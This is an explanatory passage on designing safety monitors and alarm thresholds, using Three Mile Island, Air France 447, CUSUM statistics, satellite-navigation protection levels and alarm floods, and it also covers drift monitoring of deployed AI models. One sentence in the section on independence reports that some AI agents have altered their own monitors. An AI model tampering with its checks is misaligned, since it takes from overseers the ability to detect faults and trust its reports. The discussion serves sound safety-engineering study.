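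The operators had other evidence. BTW Media lists drain piping that was hotter than normal, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump there that was filling with water, and falling coolant pressure. Together, these signs fit an open valve much better than a closed one. The fault was therefore probably diagnosable in the formal sense, by an observer with readings from every instrument, a perfect model of the plant, and no other tasks.

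Each reading also had another possible explanation. A drain pipe stays hot for a while after a relief valve has opened and closed normally. Pressure falls when a reactor shuts down, and water and radiation in the building could come from a leak elsewhere. The lamp seemed to rule out a stuck-open valve, the one explanation that covered all the readings. IChemE adds that the operators couldn't identify the loss of coolant around the core, and that there were too many alarms. The water level was hard to judge because the valve sat at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling circuit. A leak there draws water up into the tank, so a gauge on the pressuriser can read high while the reactor is losing water.

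### How long "eventually" may take

The bound in Sampath's 1995 definition excludes systems that would be useless for safety. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), describe a small example. It always reveals an error eventually, but may look normal for any length of time first, so there is no deadline by which the observer is certain to know. Bollig calls such a system diagnosable in the unbounded sense.

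Even a bound may not be enough, because the definition counts events, while the hazard depends on elapsed time. Ten events might take a second or a week. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) points out that Sampath and colleagues also assumed that a system never enters a loop of unobservable events. Without that assumption, a plant could run indefinitely while the observer saw nothing, which can happen in a real plant when a sensor is disconnected.

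The 2015 paper uses a backup battery to show how to set an alarm's deadline. If the power supply fails and the battery takes over, the alarm has to come before the battery runs out. If the battery lasts 30 minutes, an alarm that is certain to come within 40 minutes passes the formal test but can leave the equipment without power for up to 10 minutes before the alarm. For Three Mile Island, the corresponding deadline is how long the core could go on losing coolant without damage.

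Some hazards leave no time to respond after the crossing. For these, designers need the observer to be able to know of a fault before it happens, a property that *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) calls prognosability. The paper distinguishes states in which a fault may occur at the next step from states in which it is certain to occur within a finite number of steps. An alarm that waits until a fault is certain avoids false alarms, but it helps only if it sounds early enough for operators to respond. Otherwise, they have to act when a fault is only possible and accept some false alarms.

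### Rules that no record can settle

A rule can be badly worded even if its observer sees every event perfectly. Runtime verification is the study of what can be determined from the record of a running system. That record is always finite, although the system may run indefinitely. A monitor can return three verdicts: the system has broken the rule, the system has permanently satisfied it, or the record is inconclusive.

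| Rule | Record that proves a violation | Record that proves the rule satisfied for good |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the zone | Any record that contains an entry | None |
| Reach the safe state at some point | None | Any record that contains the safe state |
| Answer every alarm eventually | None | None |
| Answer every alarm within 60 seconds | An alarm and then 60 seconds without an answer | None |

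The third rule is worthless as a criterion, however reasonable it sounds, because a monitor can never reach a verdict on it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) proves this in a few lines. After any finite record, requests could keep coming and never be acknowledged, which would break the rule, or acknowledgements could keep coming, which would satisfy it. Both remain possible even when an alarm has gone unanswered for a year, since someone could still answer it the next day.

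A deadline solves the problem. Suppose an alarm sounds at 12:00:00 and someone must answer it within one minute. At 12:00:59 they can still comply. If no one has answered by 12:01:00, someone has broken the rule, and no later event can undo that. The monitor needs its own clock to detect the violation. A program that runs only when a new event arrives would miss it, because a missing answer is not an event.

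Adding a deadline changes the rule, because an answer after 75 seconds satisfies "eventually" but misses the 60-second limit. That limit therefore has to be justified by the hazard, like any other threshold, and someone has to decide whether a late answer matters.

Researchers disagree about when a rule counts as monitorable. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks define monitorability relative to what the monitor has seen so far. A rule is monitorable after a given record if some continuation would settle whether the rule is met or broken. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) describes two ways to turn this into a property of the rule itself. Most later authors require the condition to hold after every record, while Pnueli and Zaks seem to have meant that it should hold after at least one. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart use the stricter version. They call a record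 "ugly" if no continuation could lead to a verdict either way, and they count a rule as monitorable if it has no ugly records.

The two definitions can give different results for rules that contain an "or", such as "either the plant passes a self-test at start-up, or every alarm is eventually answered" (adapted from an example by Amjad and colleagues). If the plant passes the self-test, the monitor can report at once that the rule is satisfied. If the plant fails, only the second half of the rule remains, and the monitor will never report anything again. This rule is monitorable under the weaker definition but not under the stricter one. The stricter definition is clearly the right one for a safety criterion, because this monitor becomes useless exactly when the plant has failed its test. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) also notes that the choice of record can matter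 a good deal to whether a rule is monitorable.

Even the stricter definition guarantees only that a verdict remains possible. "Never enter the zone" meets this definition, but if the system stays outside the zone, its monitor never reports a verdict. That silence means only that the system hasn't entered the zone so far. Operators can easily come to read it as "safe", which the monitor can't establish.

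Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every rule of this kind combines a part that a finite record can refute with a part that no finite record can. Amjad and colleagues prove the same theorem in a new way. Take the rule "keep the pump off until the operator confirms, and the operator does confirm". A record in which the pump starts too early refutes the first part, but no finite record can refute the second, so the second part needs a deadline or should be removed from the criterion.

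### Six practical questions

The formal tests establish whether the readings contain the information needed to detect a crossing, but several things can still go wrong between the readings and a decision. Six questions cover most of these problems, and engineers can answer each one by testing before anyone relies on the signal.

| Question | What to try |
|---|---|
| Is the signal direct, or a proxy? | List everything that could make the signal differ from the quantity it stands for |
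| Does it arrive in time? | Produce a crossing in a test, and time every step up to the end of the response |
| Does it keep its meaning as the state worsens? | Run a simulation far past the boundary and look for a return to the safe reading |
| Does it fail visibly? | Disconnect the sensor, then freeze it at its last value, and look at the display |
| Is it independent of the system it watches? | Look for shared sensors, power, software and assumptions |
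| Do two observers agree? | Give both the same records separately and compare their answers |

Some indicators measure a hazard more directly than others. A position sensor on a relief valve is much better than a lamp that shows only whether the valve was commanded to close, but the hazard is escaping coolant, and a valve in the closed position can still leak. A flow meter in the discharge pipe measures the hazard more directly, though it can also break. A proxy is acceptable if someone has established how it relates to the hazard and knows when that relationship fails.

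For the second question, the time should be measured to the end of the protective action, as in the pressure example. Operators may still miss a light that comes on in time if it is on a panel nobody is facing or is one of a hundred lights. The remaining questions are harder to answer from a wiring diagram, and one aircraft accident is relevant to several of them.

### The stall warning on Air France 447

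On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The main account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French civil aviation safety investigators. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft then showed incorrect speeds, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall.

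A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. In the reduced mode, the crew still got a warning when the angle of attack passed a threshold. A synthetic voice called "Stall, stall", followed by a cricket sound. The pilot flying had pulled the nose up, and from 2:10:51 the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

The stall warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The system rejected all angle-of-attack readings when the three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, and it could not give a warning without a valid reading. The designers chose this cutoff because the sensors need enough airflow to work properly and they wanted to prevent spurious warnings. By about 2:12 the angle of attack averaged around 40 degrees, and no valid value fell below 35 degrees before the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

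The warning misled anyone who tried to learn from it. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the angle fell, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, which increased the angle, lowered the measured speed and stopped the warning.

| State of the aircraft | Stall warning |
|---|---|
| Normal flight | Silent |
| Stalled, measured speed above 60 knots | Sounding |
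| Stalled, measured speed below 60 knots | Silent |

Silence could therefore mean two opposite things, and the warning reinforced the wrong control input. Testing only near the threshold would not have revealed this, because the warning worked correctly there.

The crew didn't respond to the stall warning even when it sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot ever mentioned it, so it would be wrong to attribute the accident to the cut-off. BEA thought they might not have identified the warning, since a different alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the start of the continuous warning. They might also have doubted it, because it had sounded briefly just after the disconnection, and many crews in 17 similar incidents had been inclined to dismiss the stall warning as inconsistent. The warning had no visual display of its own, and BEA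 cites research in which people under heavy workload favour what they see over what they hear. The captain, however, returned to the cockpit only a few seconds before the continuous warning ended, and BEA concluded that the repeated starts and stops certainly made it harder for him to understand the situation.

Removing the cut-off altogether would probably bring back the false alarms on the ground that it was designed to prevent. A better rule would depend on whether the warning was already sounding when the readings became invalid. If it was silent, it would stay silent, as it should in a parked aircraft. If it was sounding, it would continue until a valid reading showed that the angle had come back down, because an aircraft that was in a stall a second earlier cannot be parked.

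After the accident, BEA recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds, according to the magazine Flying. Owain Glyndwr, a pseudonymous member of the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quoted a European certification rule that already seemed to cover this (Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe, 2012). The rule requires the warning, once it starts, to continue until the angle of attack has fallen to about where the warning began. Owain Glyndwr thought this would effectively rule out a cut-off based on speed.

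### Visible failure and independence

The same flight shows how an instrument can fail without alerting the crew to the failure. The flight computers detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent and rejected them, but the crew saw only the consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot and the change of control mode. No message identified the cause, so the crew had to work it out from a rapidly changing list of secondary faults. BEA also pointed to the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer. The bars disappeared and came back several times, and their return implied that their guidance was valid again.

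A missing reading can be informative if the observer knows when to expect one. In another of Bollig's examples, the error is invisible, but the observer sees a blank in place of the usual signal when it occurs. An observer who counts the steps infers the error from the blank. Engineers use this idea when they make a sensor send a regular "still working" message. After a set number of missed messages, the display should change to "unknown", which must not look like "normal".

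It is easy to overestimate how independent redundant sensors are. The A330 had three airspeed systems, and its flight control computers used the middle value and rejected any reading that differed too much from the other two. This protects well against one faulty probe, but ice crystals can block several at once. If two probes gave similar wrong readings, the computers could reject the only correct one. The designers had added a second check for this, which switched the control mode whenever the accepted speed fell by more than 30 knots in one second. This check works even if all three probes agree, because no airliner in cruise slows down that fast.

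The stall warning had a similar weakness. The angle-of-attack sensors were separate from the Pitot probes, but the validity rule made their readings depend on measured airspeed, so the two channels were not independent. Instruments can be linked by shared assumptions as well as by shared wiring. The worst case is a system that can alter its own monitor, as some AI agents have done.

### When two observers disagree

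Some criteria require someone to judge whether a record contains a crossing. If different people reach different answers about the same record, the criterion is not yet usable. The simplest check is to give two observers the same records and count how often they agree, but the raw percentage is misleading when crossings are rare.

Suppose two observers each read 100 records. Each marks 10 of them as crossings, and 5 of these are the same records.

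| | Second observer: crossing | Second observer: no crossing |
|---|---|---|
| **First observer: crossing** | 5 | 5 |
| **First observer: no crossing** | 5 | 85 |

The two observers agree on 90 of the 100 records, but most of that agreement comes from the many records in which nothing happened. An observer who marked no crossings would also agree on 90 records with a colleague who marked 10.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance if each observer marked the same share of records at random. Here both would mark a crossing with probability $0.1\times0.1$, and neither would with probability $0.9\times0.9$:

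$$p_e=0.01+0.81=0.82,\qquad \kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the sleeping observer gets, means no more agreement than expected by chance. The observers achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The same percentage of agreement can give very different values of kappa, depending on how common crossings are, so a universal pass mark makes little sense. If each observer had marked 50 records, with 45 in common, they would again agree on 90 out of 100, but kappa would be 0.8. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. For the 100 records in the original example, the usual approximation gives a 95% range from about 0.12 to 0.77, which is too wide to tell a poor criterion from a fairly good one. It helps to report a plainer figure beside kappa, such as how often one observer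 agreed when the other marked a crossing. In that example, they agreed half the time.

The ten disputed records are more useful than either number, because the observers can use them to find out how each interpreted the rule. Doing this would have quickly revealed the ambiguity in the Basel traffic-light scheme. The observers should then rewrite the rule and test it on new records, preferably with different observers, because the original pair now share an understanding that isn't in the text.

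Observers can have high agreement and still be wrong. Two people watching the lamp at Three Mile Island would have agreed that the valve was closed, when it was stuck open.

### The model behind the tests

All of the formal tests need a description of the system. The rank test requires $A$ and $C$, and the diagnosability test requires a list of possible runs. The monitorability test of Amjad and colleagues needs less description because it considers every conceivable continuation of a record, but it still assumes that the monitor sees the events named in the rule. Bollig, who combines monitoring with partial observation, assumes throughout that a model is available, though it may be simplified.

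Bollig notes that models standing in for an unknown environment often include runs that can't happen. The test may then find a pair of indistinguishable runs that would never occur, leading the designers to buy a sensor they don't need. Leaving out runs that can happen is worse, because the test can then pass a system that should fail. For example, a model in which a relief valve always obeys its command would pass the lamp at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

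The designers of such a model could have foreseen a stuck valve. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan describes his shift as supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant on 24 September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident. As at Three Mile Island, the plant lost feedwater, and a relief valve on the pressuriser opened and stayed open after the pressure had fallen. The model should also include instrument faults. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* allows for them by letting one event produce different readings on different occasions. A system that passes the ordinary test can fail when the test includes these faults.

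A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one, which engineers can rely on only if they have thought of every run that matters. Two runs that can really happen and look the same are enough to show a failure, and engineers can often produce them on purpose. For example, someone with a relief valve on a test bench could have held it open, sent the close command and looked at the lamp.

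## Setting the threshold when measurements are noisy

The pressure example used a fixed allowance for instrument error between the setpoint and the limit. Noise also varies from one reading to the next, so a monitor that takes readings all day has many chances to raise a false alarm.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed and a crossing raises the average reading by one standard deviation of that noise. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, 31% of safe readings trigger a false alarm and 31% of readings after a crossing trigger no alert. If engineers raise the threshold by one standard deviation, false alarms fall to 7%, but 69% of readings after a crossing trigger no alert. Averaging 16 readings reduces the noise to a quarter, and with the threshold back at the halfway point both error rates drop to about 2%, but the alert has to wait for all 16 readings. With a given instrument,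 engineers can usually reduce false alarms, missed crossings or detection delay only by accepting more of at least one of the others.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested five drift detectors, programs that compare incoming data with a reference set. In one test, each detector ran for 30 simulated days on data that had not changed. The population stability index, which compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days when it had 50 records a day, on about 12 days when it had 150, and almost never when it had 250 or more. This is mostly because, with ten histogram bars and 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of roughly 9/50 = 0.18, close to the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. Another detector, MMD, raised very few false alarms but also missed almost all of the shifts that Singh introduced, so a low false-alarm count alone doesn't show that a detector works.

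Singh also reports that a stricter significance level greatly reduced false alarms but lowered sensitivity. Statisticians would expect this trade-off, but the study's detailed tables list the same false-alarm counts with and without the stricter level. The experiment used a single dataset, and its result for small batches is more useful than this one.

### When crossings are rare

A monitor with impressive error rates can still produce alerts that are nearly all false. Take 100,000 runs, where a run could be a flight, a batch in a chemical plant or a task given to an AI agent. Ten of them contain a crossing. The monitor catches 99% of crossings and wrongly flags 1% of safe runs, so it produces

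$$0.99\times 10 = 9.9 \text{ true alerts},\qquad 0.01\times 99{,}990\approx 1{,}000 \text{ false alerts}.$$

About 1% of alerts are real ($9.9/1{,}009.8$). People often expect 99%, because they confuse the chance of an alert given a crossing with the chance of a crossing given an alert. The chance of a crossing given an alert also depends on the base rate, which is how common crossings are. If 10,000 of the 100,000 runs contained a crossing, 92% of the same monitor's alerts would be real.

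Improving the catch rate from 99% to 100% would barely raise the share of alerts that are real above 1%, because the false alerts come from safe runs. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one safe run in 10,000. Few single measurements have a false-alarm rate that low, so engineers usually add a second check. The table assumes that all checks have the same error rates and err independently.

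| Rule for raising an alert | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Crossings missed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Both of two checks | 10 | 50% | 0.2 |
| Either of two checks | 1,990 | 0.5% | 0.001 |
| At least two of three checks | 30 | 25% | 0.003 |

Requiring both checks to agree removes 99% of the false alerts and doubles the missed crossings. That adds few misses here, but a second check that catches only 80% of crossings would leave about two of the ten undetected. A second check that takes time also delays detection. The two-out-of-three rule produces fewer false alerts and misses fewer crossings than a single check, but it requires three instruments.

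This calculation depends most on whether the two checks are independent. Suppose half of the first monitor's false alerts have a cause that also triggers the second, such as a shared sensor or a shared assumption. The second check then confirms those 500 and removes nearly all the others, leaving about 505 false alerts and 10 true ones. About 2% of the remaining alerts are real, compared with 50% if the checks were independent. Ice caused this kind of shared failure on Air France 447 when it blocked several airspeed probes at once.

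An alert that is correct 1% of the time may still be worth having. Reviewing the 1,010 alerts at five minutes each takes 84 hours, which is worthwhile if a crossing means an explosion and someone can review the alerts before it happens. But a threshold that produces this many false alarms is a very bad choice if each alert shuts down a refinery.

### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor that judges each reading separately loses information. Twenty slightly high readings together are strong evidence of a change, even if none is remarkable alone. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954 to use such evidence.

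The procedure compares two descriptions of the readings. Let $f$ be their probability density before the change and $g$ their density after it. For each new reading $X_n$, the monitor computes the likelihood ratio $\Lambda_n$, which is above 1 if the reading fits the changed state better. It then updates a running score:

$$\Lambda_n=\frac{g(X_n)}{f(X_n)},\qquad W_n=\max\{0,\;W_{n-1}+\log\Lambda_n\},\qquad W_0=0.$$

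The alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. The score never goes below zero, because a long safe period would otherwise push it far below zero and delay the alarm after a real change.

If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the mean shifts from 0 to 1, the update simplifies to $\log\Lambda_n=X_n-0.5$. Six invented readings illustrate the calculation.

| Reading | Reading minus 0.5 | Score afterwards |
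|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The score tends to fall by 0.5 per reading and keeps returning to zero until the shift, after which it tends to climb by 0.5 per reading.

To choose the threshold, engineers first decide how often they can tolerate a false alarm. If they want at least $\gamma$ readings between false alarms on average, a threshold of $\log\gamma$ is enough, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) sets out. The average delay is then roughly $\log\gamma$ divided by the average climb per reading. For one false alarm per 10,000 readings,

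$$h=\log 10{,}000\approx 9.2,\qquad \text{delay}\approx\frac{9.2}{0.5}\approx 18 \text{ readings}.$$

A monitor that checks one reading at a time would need a threshold of 3.72 standard deviations for the same false-alarm rate. After the shift, only about one reading in 300 exceeds that value, so the average delay is about 300 readings.

The threshold of 9.2 is somewhat cautious. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives $e^h$ as a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm, and the actual time can be much longer. A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund puts it at about 64,000 readings for this example. Under the same approximation, a threshold of about 7.4 would give one false alarm per 10,000 readings and a delay of 15 readings.

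Reducing false alarms adds little delay. Allowing one per 100,000 readings instead of one per 10,000 raises the threshold by 2.3 and the delay by fewer than five readings. Small shifts, however, take much longer to detect. If the average moves by half a standard deviation, and the engineers design the procedure for that shift, the delay is about 74 readings, because the climb per reading depends on the square of the shift.

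A single-reading threshold can be the better choice for large, sudden changes. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a tutorial, notes that such a threshold gives the best chance of an alarm at the moment of the change. If the average reading jumps by four standard deviations, the 3.72 threshold detects the change in fewer than two readings on average, while the CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation takes about three. Operators who need to detect both slow leaks and burst pipes can run both rules, provided they count the false alarms from both.

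CUSUM eventually detects any lasting shift it was designed for, so it misses a crossing only by raising the alarm too late. If the operator needs to know within 10 readings, a procedure with an average delay of 18 readings will miss most crossings. The margin before the safety limit has to cover the full response time, including this delay, which averages 1.8 seconds at ten readings a second and 18 days at one a day.

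The mathematician Gary Lorden gave this trade-off its usual formal statement in 1971. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he proposed considering only procedures whose average time to a false alarm is at least $\gamma$ and comparing them by their worst-case average delay. The worst case is taken over both the moment of the change and the readings just before it. A change is hardest to catch when the score is at zero. Lorden showed that CUSUM is close to the best procedure when false alarms are rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly the best for every $\gamma$ above 1.

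In *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) compared CUSUM with the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change instead of keeping only the strongest. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is optimal when the change comes in the distant future, after many false alarms and resets. They found a significant difference between the two procedures only for small changes.

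### When the distributions are unknown

The proof of exact optimality assumes that the engineers know both $f$ and $g$ and that the readings are independent. Real monitors often violate these assumptions, and the effect on false alarms can be large. Suppose a faulty data logger records every reading twice, so that each piece of evidence counts double and the threshold of 9.2 works like one of 4.6. By Siegmund's approximation, the average time to a false alarm falls from about 64,000 readings to about 1,250. Ordinary slow fluctuations, such as a temperature that stays high all afternoon, have a similar but milder effect. If engineers know how successive readings depend on each other, they can include that dependence in the likelihood ratio. CUSUM then remains nearly optimal for many such processes when false alarms are rare.

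Knowing the distributions is harder when the readings are text or images. Nobody can write down the probability density of the notes that a hospital's AI scribe drafts from consultations, or say in advance how those notes will go wrong. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, replace both distributions with a betting game. The monitor starts with a calibration set, a sample of outputs from before any change. At each step:

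1. The bettor, which can be a program, looks at the past outputs and chooses a way to score the next one, such as "mentions a drug by the wrong name". The score should be high if the suspected change has happened.
2. The next output arrives, and the monitor computes the return $r_t$, which is the output's score minus the average score in the calibration set.
3. The monitor updates the total wealth with a bet size $\lambda_t$ that the bettor also chose in advance:

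$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t),\qquad M_0=0.$$

The alarm sounds when the wealth $M_t$ reaches, say, 10,000. If nothing has changed, the returns average zero whatever the bettor chooses. The wealth then grows by one unit per step on average, because of the 1 in the first bracket, so false alarms come on average no sooner than every 10,000 steps. If the bettor has found a real change and gains 10% at every step, the wealth passes 10,000 after 72 steps. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the bettor changes what it looks for as evidence comes in, which would invalidate the guarantee of a conventional procedure.

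With a calibration set of limited size, the average return is only approximately zero, so the guarantee is asymptotic and becomes exact as the set grows. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, as few as 30 examples kept false alarms under control. On three real streams of text or images, including one from a clinical AI scribe, the adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm level. The bettor must never use the calibration set to choose its scores. The method no longer assumes known distributions, but it still assumes independent outputs, so twenty notes about one patient could trigger an alarm.

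Even a correctly detected change may be harmless. For example, the scribe might start receiving notes from a new clinic and handle them well. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that detectors of changed data are prone to false alarms on such harmless shifts. One alternative is to monitor the model's losses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a crossing as an excessive rise in a model's risk above its level under nominal conditions. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also tracks risk, using a betting method that limits false alarms and, under some conditions, bounds the detection time. Risk is closer to what operators care about, but measuring it requires someone to find out which outputs were wrong, and for a prediction about next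 year the answer may come far too late.

### Bounding an error that nobody can see

In satellite navigation, the danger is a large difference between an aircraft's true position and the position its receiver calculates. The receiver can't measure this error. If it could, it would correct the position. Instead, it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a very small, stated probability. The receiver alerts the crew when the protection level exceeds the largest error the current manoeuvre can tolerate.

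That tolerance is the alert limit, which ICAO's *Annex 10* (2018), the standard of the UN agency for civil aviation, defines as "the error tolerance not to be exceeded without issuing an alert". It also defines a time-to-alert, the longest permitted time between the system going out of tolerance and the alert. CAAP's *Amendment to CAR ANS Part 6* (2023), the Philippine version of the standard, sets different limits depending on what the aircraft is doing. The horizontal limit is 7.4 kilometres over an ocean, 556 metres on an approach without vertical guidance and 40 metres on an approach with it. For Category I precision approaches, which bring the aircraft lower before the pilot must see the runway, the vertical limit is between 10 and 35 metres, and a limit above 10 metres is allowed only after a safety analysis of the specific system design.

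For example, APV-I, the less demanding type of approach with vertical guidance, has limits of 40 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically. The international standard allows 10 seconds for the alert and a 2 in 10 million chance per approach that the position is out of tolerance without a timely alert.

Suppose the designers give half of that risk, 1 in 10 million, to vertical errors, and treat the error as one draw from a normal distribution per approach. A normal error goes beyond 5.33 standard deviations, in either direction, about once in 10 million draws. The vertical protection level is therefore

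$$\text{VPL}=5.33\,\sigma_v,$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the vertical error. The receiver estimates it from the expected accuracy of each satellite's signal and from where the satellites are in the sky. If $\sigma_v$ is 6 metres, the protection level is 32 metres and the approach can go ahead. If the receiver then loses a satellite and $\sigma_v$ rises to 10 metres, the protection level is 53 metres. This is over the limit, so the crew gets an alert and breaks off the approach or changes to one that needs less precision.

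The true error may have been 3 metres throughout. With a standard deviation of 10 metres, an error above 50 metres has a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million, so practically every such alert is false in the sense used for the 100,000 runs. The rule is still well designed, because breaking off an approach is safe and causes little disruption, and the alerts are rare enough that crews take them seriously. Whatever the true error, an alert also means that the available signals no longer support the required accuracy.

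This makes the boundary usable in the cockpit, where nobody can tell whether the position is wrong by more than 50 metres. The receiver can continuously check whether the bound is above 50 metres, and the check requires no judgement. The designers have moved the uncertainty from the operator's decision into a calculation that specialists can check in advance. Aviation gives procedures different names according to whether they require this kind of protection. A required navigation performance (RNP) specification requires performance monitoring and alerting, whereas an area navigation (RNAV) specification, as CAAF's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Volume I* (2026) records, does not.

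The protection level is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. If the real standard deviation is 50% larger than the receiver assumes, the chance of an error beyond the protection level rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 2,600. This matters most when the protection level is just under the alert limit, because an error slightly larger than the protection level would also exceed the limit. Errors that don't follow a normal distribution can have the same effect, and nobody has enough data to measure directly what happens once in 10 million approaches. A counterfeit signal, or one that bounces off a hangar, can also shift the calculated position while the inputs to the protection level look normal.

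Some of these assumptions are in the standard itself. ICAO requires that the chance of a GPS satellite's range error exceeding 4.42 times its broadcast bound, with no alert reaching the receiver within 10 seconds, be at most 1 in 100,000 per hour. For a satellite that broadcasts a bound of 2.4 metres, the limit applies to errors above 10.6 metres. The performance requirements also assume a "fault-free" receiver, one with no failures that affect the integrity of its output. A broken receiver could therefore display a reassuring protection level even if every satellite met the standard.

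The same annex sets waiting times for monitors on precision distance-measuring equipment, a ground beacon that tells aircraft how far away they are. If the beacon's error stays beyond its limit for more than one second, the monitor must stop the transmission and warn a control point. For a loss of sensitivity, the wait is five or ten seconds, depending on the mode of operation. These waits reduce false alarms from brief disturbances but add a short, known delay. The annex also has a good rule for monitors that break. If any part of the monitor fails, the result must be the same as if the beacon had failed. This prevents pilots from relying on an unmonitored signal, though they sometimes lose a usable one.

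### How many alarms an operator can handle

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny for one instrument can be unmanageable for a control room. Take a console with 500 monitored variables, each checked once a second by a CUSUM that gives one false alarm per 10,000 readings. In ten minutes the operator gets

$$\frac{500\times 600}{10{,}000}=30 \text{ false alarms}.$$

The usual benchmark is an average of less than one alarm per 10 minutes in normal operation. It comes from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a guide to alarm systems first published in 1999. The engineers might allow half of that rate for false alarms, to leave room for real ones. Each variable can then have one false alarm per 600,000 readings, which requires raising the threshold from 9.2 to 13.3. This lengthens the delay from 18 seconds to about 27, which is worth accepting unless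 the hazard develops within half a minute.

*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals, found that only about a third met the benchmark. Roughly another quarter had between one and two alarms per 10 minutes, which EEMUA calls manageable. At an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998, operators had been receiving 300 to 400 alarms a day, two or three times the recommended rate. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, investigators found that the operators routinely ignored alarms, and one incident had produced 8,500.

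Emergencies pose a different problem because most of the alarms may be true. When a plant loses power or cooling, hundreds of variables cross their thresholds, often for the same reason. According to ABB, which makes industrial control systems, EEMUA's figure for the first 10 minutes after a major upset is under 10 alarms. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, which draws on EEMUA and on the ISA's alarm standard, ISA-18.2, defines an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the system from switching in and out of the flood state when the rate hovers around either one.

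The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 followed a flood of alarms far beyond this. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms. Even if they had split them evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, understand it and act. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the case summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes and says it made the operators' response less effective. The control panel's displays gave no overview of the process to help them see how the alarms were related. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, a fault much like the one behind the lamp at Three Mile Island.

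Higher thresholds would have done little for those operators, since a real disturbance soon passes any reasonable threshold. Engineers can do more by deciding beforehand which alarms need a human response and suppressing those that only follow from another alarm. The alarm flood is also defined and observable, so it could have its own response, such as an automatic shutdown or a standing order to stop the unit. HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

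## Writing the rule in advance, and whether people follow it

An operator who sees that a line has been crossed still has to decide whether to act, often when stopping is expensive and the danger is uncertain. Committing to a rule in advance moves that decision to a time when nobody is under pressure. The people who set the threshold can study past data and consult those who will bear the cost. During the event, the operator only has to compare a reading with the threshold. This helps junior staff in particular, since a first officer who points out that the aircraft is past an agreed limit isn't questioning the captain's skill.

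The drawback of writing a rule in advance is that its writer can't foresee every situation. The rule will sometimes require a stop that an experienced person on the spot considers pointless, and if this happens often, people may start to ignore it. Airlines have had this problem for many years with their rule for abandoning a landing.

### The stabilised approach

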